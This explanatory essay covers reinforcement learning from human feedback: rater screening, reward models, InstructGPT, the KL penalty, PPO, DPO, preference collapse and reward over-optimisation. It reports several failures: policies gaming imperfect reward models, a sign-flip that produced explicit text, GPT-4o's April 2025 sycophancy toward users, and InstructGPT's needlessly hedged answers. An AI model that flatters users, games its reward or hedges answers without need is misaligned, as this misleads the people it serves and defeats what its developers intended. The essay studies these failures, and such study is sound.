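The speed of data collection made the problem harder to catch. The researchers sent outputs to raters throughout training and typically needed answers within about 30 minutes, so the reward model could already have trained on a poor rater's choices by the time Scale AI identified that person. They collected comparisons this way because, as with Pong, the summaries were worse when all the comparisons used outputs from the starting model. Raters preferred the summaries from the version trained with fresh comparisons about 65% of the time, although fresh comparisons made no difference for the style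 tasks.

To identify poor raters, Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, then dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This screens out people who click at random, but it can also screen out careful readers with unusual tastes.

During training for happy continuations, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had followed instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

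### Bringing raters closer to the researchers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct these problems in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which provided most of the method that InstructGPT later used. They trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They returned to comparing two outputs at a time and collected the comparisons in large batches, retraining after each batch on all the comparisons so far. Working in batches gave them time to check the raters' work.

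The researchers also supervised the raters much more closely. New raters practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these summaries they learned immediately which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest raters. Before reading the original post, raters had to write down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

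Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and said they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. This gives a single reward model a clear target, because the raters are estimating what the researchers would choose and a different choice counts as an error. The researchers thought this acceptable for summaries, but probably not for tasks where people disagree about what a system should do. For those tasks, they wrote, people from the affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as raters.

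The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The improvement carried over to news articles, which the models had not trained on. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that, after adjusting for length, the larger feedback-trained model's news summaries were rated higher than human-written ones.

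On the Reddit posts, the models had learned to write longer summaries, and the extra length explained about a third of the advantage that human feedback gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model over supervised training. The reward model favoured length more strongly than people did. In one test, raters made small edits to improve summaries. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, while the reward model gave it the higher score only 63% of the time.

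Training harder against the reward model also stopped helping after a while. With an earlier version of the reward model, summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores from the model went with lower approval from raters.

### InstructGPT

Nearly half the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT were requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Others were factual questions, requests for ideas or parts of a chat. Over 96% of the prompts were in English. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings of outputs matched the researchers' own.

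The three stages of training used different sets of prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What raters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Mostly raters | A good answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Mostly customers | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a rater's ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The reward model used the standard Bradley-Terry loss for each pair.

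When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. This happened because the same outputs appear in many pairs. In a ranking of nine, each output belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the network to the same output eight times.

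The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, the group of examples that the program uses for one adjustment of the network. The network scores each of the nine outputs only once, and the program calculates all 36 differences from those scores, which also saves a lot of computing. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine outputs does not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

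The 36 comparisons all come from one ranking, though, rather than from 36 separate judgments. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. A ranking cannot contain a cyclic preference, so it hides any cycles that separate questions might have revealed. When only one person ranks the outputs for a prompt, the data also cannot show whether another rater would have ranked them differently.

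InstructGPT also encouraged raters to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, but dropped those pairs before training. A rater's view that two answers were equally good therefore had no direct effect on the answers' scores. Christiano and colleagues had counted a tie as half a win for each side, which pulled the scores together.

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted choices better, but its training was less stable, and using it would have required far more computing.

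Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

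For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3. On customers' prompts, human feedback therefore improved the responses more than making the model a hundred times larger did, and it took far less computing.

The instructions to raters affected the results here too. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from choices made under different priorities from those in the evaluation.

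InstructGPT's answers could also be needlessly cautious. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the answer was that nobody could predict this accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly responsible, because they had asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Raters may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have scored such answers higher even when the outcome was fairly clear.

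## Training the policy against the reward model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained each policy on two million of its own outputs, scored by the reward model.

Training the policy only to score as highly as possible doesn't work. Ziegler and colleagues tried it with rewards from the classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews. Given a passage from a novel about a woman in love, the policy continued with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores for strings of happy words were unreliable, and some were very high.

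### The objective

To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, ρ).

The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average score of the outputs y that the policy produces. In the second term, ρ is the reference model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

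KL(π, ρ) = E[ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))].

The average is again over the policy's own outputs. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further.

In practice, the program subtracts β · ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) from the score of each output. Suppose the one-sentence answer about sleep scores 1.2, and the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce it. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with β = 0.1 the answer's reward falls to 0.9.

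Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It also encourages variety, because the penalty on an output grows as the policy makes that output more likely. In the style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because raters judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep it coherent and on topic.

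The penalty is much better at preventing strange outputs than at preserving variety. If the reference model is equally likely to write a sentence or a plan, a policy that never writes the plan has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 points. If a policy always produces an output the reference model would write once in a billion attempts, the penalty is about 2.1 points.

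For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they chose a target divergence instead and adjusted β automatically to reach it. The target for happy continuations was 10, which means a typical output is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

### One round of PPO

Developers need a way to adjust the model's billions of parameters to meet the objective. All the language models in the founding papers were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. One round of PPO goes roughly as follows.

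1. The program draws a batch of prompts and the policy writes an answer to each. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for the style tasks.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. In InstructGPT, it calculated the penalty separately for each token.
3. Another network, called the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The program compares this estimate with the actual reward to calculate the advantage. If the value function expected 0.7 and the one-sentence answer earned 0.9, the advantage is 0.2. If the plan earned 0.4, its advantage is −0.3.
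4. The program makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable. With the usual settings, a token's probability gains nothing further from the update once it has moved 20% in the favoured direction. Ziegler and colleagues went over each batch four times.
5. The program adjusts the value function to make better estimates, then starts the next round with new prompts and the updated policy.

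With batches of 1,024, two million outputs take about 2,000 rounds. The 20% limit restricts how much the policy changes within one round, because the answers in a batch become a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot. The KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves from where it started training.

### InstructGPT's pre-training term

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their models worse at some tasks outside the customers' prompts, including answering questions about a passage and translating from French to English. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use models that hadn't been trained this way.

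To fix this, they added a third term to the objective, γ · E[ln π(x)], where x is now a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. This term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the performance losses on all the tests and barely changed how often raters preferred the model. The model even did better than GPT-3 on one test of common-sense completions, though it still did worse on translation and on two question-answering tests.

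Raising β was simpler, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the two question-answering tests. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the models only on the prompts used in this stage of training, which were mostly unlike the tests.

### The best possible policy

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, let

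π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that no policy does better than π*:

1. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β ln Z.
2. Substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*).
3. The policy has no effect on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π, π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

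Training with the penalty is thus equivalent to bringing the policy as close as possible to a fixed target, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasise. Z is the same for every output, so the odds between two outputs are simple:

π*(A) / π*(B) = ρ(A) / ρ(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing here, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined.

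Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and the reward model scores A higher by ln(7/3) because raters chose A seven times in ten. With β = 1, the policy also produces A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of A rise to (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1.

The objective favours this outcome when β is small. Moving from an even split to always producing A raises the expected reward by 0.42 and the divergence by 0.69. With β = 1, the divergence penalty rises by 0.69, which is more than the gain in reward, but with β = 0.1 it rises by only 0.07.

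The table shows how often the best policy produces A, again starting from an even split.

| Raters' choices for A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. These values are not strictly comparable, because some developers rescale the reward model's scores first. Ziegler and colleagues scaled them to a standard deviation of 1, whereas Ouyang and colleagues only shifted them by a constant.

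In practice, a policy may also fall short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward for a small model and found that their policy's reward was still well below it after two million outputs, although longer training closed most of the gap.

### When a majority becomes a near-certainty

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect, in which the policy virtually disregards a minority's preference. They point out that this can happen even if the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly, so improving the reward model cannot fix it.

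Whether the policy's exaggeration of the majority view needs correcting depends on why the raters disagreed. If A is a correct answer and 30% of raters misread it, the policy should produce A every time. Slocum and colleagues accept that this exaggeration can help, much as a majority vote filters out individual errors. They trained on a dataset with 37% disagreement between raters, much of which researchers attribute to random noise.

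A policy that almost always gives the same kind of answer can be reasonable even when users disagree. Suppose 70% of users who ask about sleep want one sentence, 30% want a plan, and the policy cannot tell who is asking. If it always writes one sentence, 70% of users get what they want. If it writes a sentence 70% of the time and a plan 30% of the time, the share falls to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Matching the proportions gives the minority a chance of a plan, but it also gives many users the wrong format at random. Information about the user would help both groups.

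The case for variety is stronger when one person will see many outputs. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. If only the less popular technique works, a policy that has collapsed onto the more popular one will fail however many times it tries. People asking for story ideas are also worse off if every request produces the same idea.

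Xiao and colleagues are more concerned with decisions that depend on proportions. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A policy that always recommends the more popular dish doesn't show the split. However, a single answer could state the percentages, so the chain doesn't need a policy that recommends each dish in proportion to its popularity.

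### Where the collapse comes from

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The mathematics supports the second view, because without any penalty the best policy always produces the top-scoring output, even if only a 51% majority prefers it.

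But the penalty has faults of its own. One is that it preserves the reference model's biases. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy matches the reward model's preference proportions only if β is 1 and the reference model gives the outputs equal probabilities. If the reference model is ten times as likely to write B as A, and a 70% majority prefers A, the policy will write A only 19% of the time even with β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues add that when two outputs have equal scores, training leaves the odds between them unchanged, whatever the value of β.

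Two individual answers rarely start with equal probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it usually shrinks rapidly with length. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two models, the reference model often assigned one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability. The 50-50 example is more realistic if A and B stand for kinds of answer, such as all short answers and all long answers.

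Slocum and colleagues identify another fault in using a single β to weight both terms of the KL divergence. The cross-entropy term keeps the policy near text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and the entropy term, which is subtracted, measures variety. Developers who lower β to let the policy move further from the reference model therefore also lose variety.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

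Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy term its own weight, α. The best policy's odds then depend on the score gap divided by α instead of β. With α = 1, a 70% majority gets 70% of the outputs if the reference model favored neither side. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method produced more varied stories than ordinary training, with less garbled text than the usual approach of sampling more randomly. It worked best at settings between ordinary training and full proportionality, because pushing variety further lowered quality.

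Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for departing from the reference model with a bonus for varied outputs, which makes each output's probability proportional to exp(r(y)). This is impractical on its own because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers and would take up much of the probability. Their working version therefore keeps the ordinary penalty for text that is very improbable under the reference model. It reduced the KL divergence between the policy's proportions and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on a smaller model. These results show closer agreement with the reward model, but not necessarily with people.

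Other methods change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces, so that all good outputs become equally probable. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both on language tasks and in molecule design. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which reduces the reward for common outcomes and makes each outcome's probability proportional to its original reward.

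*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a model to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, rather than to score each output. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats under that model. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without a KL penalty, such a policy keeps a mixture of outputs exactly when no single output beats every other by a majority. It would therefore mix the three outputs that form a cycle of preferences. In the sleep example, however, the one-sentence answer beats the plan by 70% to 30%, so Nash learning would also produce that answer every time.

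### Direct preference optimisation

PPO requires developers to run several large networks at once. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which avoids most of this by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) + β ln Z.

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and β ln Z cancels. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes the logistic function of

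β ln(π(A) / ρ(A)) − β ln(π(B) / ρ(B)).

Developers can now fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with the same cross-entropy loss used to train a reward model. Training requires no new answers from the policy and no separate reward model or value function.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which predicts that 53% of raters will choose A. If 70% chose A, training continues to lower the loss by pushing the probabilities further apart. The fit is best when the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of 4,800, the same as with PPO.

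DPO removes the reward model as a separate network but keeps its assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls β ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) the implicit reward. This reward depends only on the prompt and the output, because neither the policy π nor the reference model ρ receives information about the rater. If one rater wants plans and another wants sentences, their comparisons push the same implicit reward in opposite directions.

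The implicit reward is also undefined for outputs to which the reference model gives zero probability, and unreliable for those to which it gives very low probability. When a dataset contains only one choice for each pair, as most of InstructGPT's data did, the loss for a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards grows. The losing output's probability relative to the winner's can then fall towards zero, whatever the value of β, unless training stops early or the pairs have enough in common to limit each other's gaps.

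### Over-optimisation

Unlike preference collapse, which can occur even with a perfect reward model, over-optimisation happens because reward models are imperfect. The policy learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this with summaries, but measuring it properly would have required an enormous number of human judgments.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to choose the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

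The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d · (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b means that developers can train for longer before the results get worse. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did barely better than chance.

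The researchers found a similar rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs from an unchanged policy and picks the one with the highest score. The formula they worked out from results for n up to 1,000 also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones, and that the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop diverging sooner, as ending training early would have done. The researchers warn that the penalty result may depend on their particular settings.

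The gold model always picked the output it scored higher, so its choices contained no disagreement or random errors. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require raters who disagree, and can arise from a finite set of perfectly consistent choices.

### Why the true score falls

When people select outputs by an imperfect score, the selected outputs will on average be worse than their scores suggest. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average will then, on average, be only 1 point better than average, because the other point comes from error. Gao and colleagues note that under this explanation true quality should still rise with the score, only more slowly, so the fall they measured must have another cause.

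*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates one possible cause in a toy world of two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inside room. The policy that trained alongside the reward function mostly stayed there, so the comparisons rarely covered the outside room, and the learned reward function accidentally gave some places outside very high scores. Many new policies trained from scratch on the finished reward function earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks solved the problem, because the networks rarely made the same errors.

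In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues found that the better the original policy became, the worse the new policies did. Comparisons from a highly trained policy mostly showed good running, and the researchers suspect that the reward function learned too little about bad running to guide a new policy early in training. In the Pong failure, by contrast, the comparisons came only from an untrained policy.

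DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

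The reasoning is similar to that for choosing the best of many random draws. Comparisons provide information only about the outputs they include, and M comparisons include at most 2M outputs. If output quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 outputs is about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9, so each further improvement requires far more candidates. Under this rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 15%.

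Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that developers should raise the KL limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. A lower limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. The rule also held when the researchers added random errors to the choices, but all the choices came from one gold model, so the experiment does not cover raters with different tastes.

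### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

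By this time OpenAI was combining several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, so training on their votes probably made the model more agreeable.

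OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The results of automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction.

The trial results show that users approved of many of the sycophantic answers. This makes the episode closer to the copied summaries, which raters preferred, than to the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a KL penalty, which no reader would have chosen. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The evidence for any single cause is limited, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

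In its first account, OpenAI also raised a problem that better feedback would not solve. It wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", and said it would let users choose between several default personalities.

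## What a single reward model assumes, and why developers use one

Developers use one set of scores to train chatbots for hundreds of millions of people. The reasoning behind this has five premises, and the last two are supposed to follow from the other three.

1. Each rater has a stable utility for every output.
2. Each rater's choices follow that utility, apart from random errors.
3. All raters have the same utility.
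4. Developers can therefore ignore who made each choice.
5. The fitted score is therefore the right target for every user.

### How the premises fit together

Deriving the Bradley-Terry formula requires only premises 1 and 2, which are about one person. If a rater's utility for the sleep plan changed between morning and evening, there would be no fixed number to estimate. If the rater's errors all favoured one kind of output, as with the copied summaries, the score would include that bias. If both premises hold, developers can fit a reward model to one rater's choices. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doubt even this, because what a person wants depends on context and changes over time.

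Pooling several people's choices requires a shared utility. Suppose two raters both value the one-sentence answer at 1.2 and the plan at 0.4, and make errors of the same typical size. Each picks the one-sentence answer 69% of the time. Knowing which rater made a choice doesn't help predict it, so developers can ignore the rater's identity.

A single reward model also assumes that all raters are equally prone to error. If half the raters are careful and half click at random, an output that the careful ones pick 90% of the time wins only 70% of the pooled choices. With enough data, the better output still wins, but its margin understates how strongly the careful raters prefer it. Developers who knew which raters were careful could give them more weight.

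Treating disagreement as noise is the same assumption as premise 3, because raters who have the same utility can disagree only through random error. Casper and colleagues write the usual model of a piece of feedback as f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the example and ε is random noise. Nothing in the formula distinguishes one human from another, so any difference between two raters must go into ε. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes RLHF as assuming one true reward function that people's choices reflect with some noise.

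Premise 5 needs the further assumption that users want what raters want. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what each prompt's writer had intended, but they warn that raters could misread it. Raters also couldn't see where an answer would be used, so even if they all agreed, they could be wrong about what users wanted.

The assumption of a shared utility did little harm in the earliest experiments. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever the first has a higher total reward. Several contractors filled the role of their one human overseer. But the researchers had fixed each goal in advance, so a contractor who preferred to see the hopping robot fall over was making a mistake. Later developers used the same formula for requests such as "Write a story about a wise frog", for which nobody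 had defined a good story.

### The case for pooling

Cost is one reason to pool different raters' comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 guidebook, gives rules of thumb of $2 to $5 for a comparison judged by three people and 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for a finished dataset, which puts the total between $200,000 and $2.5 million. If raters share a utility function, a second opinion on the same pair only helps correct errors, and the money may be better spent on a new prompt. This is why most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater.

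Fitting a separate reward model to each person would also leave each model with very little data. In the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Few users would ever make that many comparisons, so a personal reward model has to be trained partly on other people's choices.

Many tasks also have standards that almost everyone shares, for example, that a program should run. InstructGPT's raters recorded whether an answer followed the instruction, made up facts, or respected stated limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. A rater who prefers the worse answer on one of these points has probably missed something, and averaging over many raters corrects for that. Shared standards cover only part of what people ask for, since about 57% of the customer prompts were for open-ended writing or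 brainstorming. Even these requests have some shared standards, such as that a story about a wise frog should include the frog.

A product also needs a default, because a chatbot has to answer people it knows nothing about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Users can then ask for a different tone, length or format.

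A single reward model can accommodate such requests because the prompt is one of its inputs. If a user adds "answer in one sentence", the one-sentence answer about sleep should score higher, whoever the user is. A single reward model therefore favors the same answer for everyone only when they send the same text. A preference written in the prompt is no longer hidden context. Writing preferences down works less well for people who don't know what they want until they see it, or who don't think to ask.

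Some rules should not vary with the user. OpenAI's hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, prohibit helping anyone make a bomb. A reward model that scored bomb-making instructions highly for users who wanted them would undermine that rule. OpenAI also argues that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, which is easier when the standard is public and the same for everyone.

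These arguments support different premises. Shared standards are a reason to believe that raters have the same utility, at least on matters like accuracy. The need for defaults and common rules is a reason to have one target even if people disagree, but it doesn't settle what that target should be. OpenAI can forbid help with bombs without establishing that raters agree, and it accepts that many questions have no single morally correct answer that everyone would endorse. The best default for a divided population may also differ from the score that best fits its pooled choices. Conitzer and colleagues call pooling diverse raters an opaque or flawed way to aggregate preferences.

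### InstructGPT's tests on new raters

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which people had supplied the training data. They hired new raters through the same two companies, Upwork and Scale AI, but did not give them the screening test. The new raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters.

The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group once. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out, compared with 72.4% for raters in the groups they had trained on.

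These results are good evidence that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of about 40 people. Most of what the reward models had learned also applied to raters whose choices were not in their training data, though the drop of 2.8 percentage points suggests that a small part was specific to the training raters.

However, neither test shows that raters agree with one another. Two groups could each prefer InstructGPT's answer for 85% of prompts and still disagree about 30% of the prompts, if their exceptions didn't overlap. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline. In one example that the researchers selected, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced a list of further writing exercises, while InstructGPT began the story. People with very different tastes in fiction would choose InstructGPT's answer.

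The test with five groups has a different weakness. A small drop in accuracy on the fifth group shows that the groups are alike on average, but not that the raters within them are alike. Suppose again that 70% of raters always want one sentence about sleep and 30% always want a plan, and that each group contains the same mixture. A reward model fitted to four of the groups will favour the one-sentence answer, and so will correctly predict 70% of choices both in those groups and in the fifth. Accuracy doesn't drop, and the figures would be the same if all the raters had the same utility but wavered, choosing the one-sentence answer 70% of the time.

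The raters' rate of agreement is just as ambiguous. The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the new raters 77.3%, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high for such a complex task. For comparison, researchers judging summaries in the earlier project by Stiennon and colleagues had agreed 73% of the time. Here are two ways to get 72.6%:

- All raters share a utility, every pair is equally difficult, and each rater picks the better output about 84% of the time.
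- Raters all agree on 45% of pairs. On the other 55%, half of them firmly want one output and half firmly want the other.

The two cases also set different accuracy limits for a reward model that doesn't take the rater's identity into account. In the first, it could predict up to 84% of choices. In the second, it could predict at most 72.6%, because any prediction on a disputed pair would be wrong for about half the raters. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4%. If that figure and the agreement rate describe similar pairs, the reward models were well short of the limit in the first case and almost exactly at it in the second. More training would help in the first case, but in the second, nearly all of the remaining errors would come from differences in what raters wanted.

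### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that their raters speak for everyone. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", they describe the groups who influenced the result. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they made their choices as part of a paid job. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts, but a customer's aims can conflict with those of its users, for example if a company wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. OpenAI had selected most of these customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the employees' networks.

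Casper and colleagues add that about half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. OpenAI's screening for agreement with the researchers leaves raters who are more alike, which makes premise 3 more plausible, but who may be less like the users, which makes premise 5 less plausible.

Ouyang and colleagues say they aimed to show that the method can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. They acknowledge that having several contractors judge the same outputs could reveal where they disagree, and therefore "where a single model is unlikely to align to all of them". They also question whether the average preference is the right target, and suggest that when text particularly affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight. Developers can do that only if they know who made each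 choice, and under premise 4 they ignore that information.

The researchers propose training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, though they warn that such models could still affect people outside those groups. The reward model they used assumes a shared utility, but they evidently did not believe that assumption.

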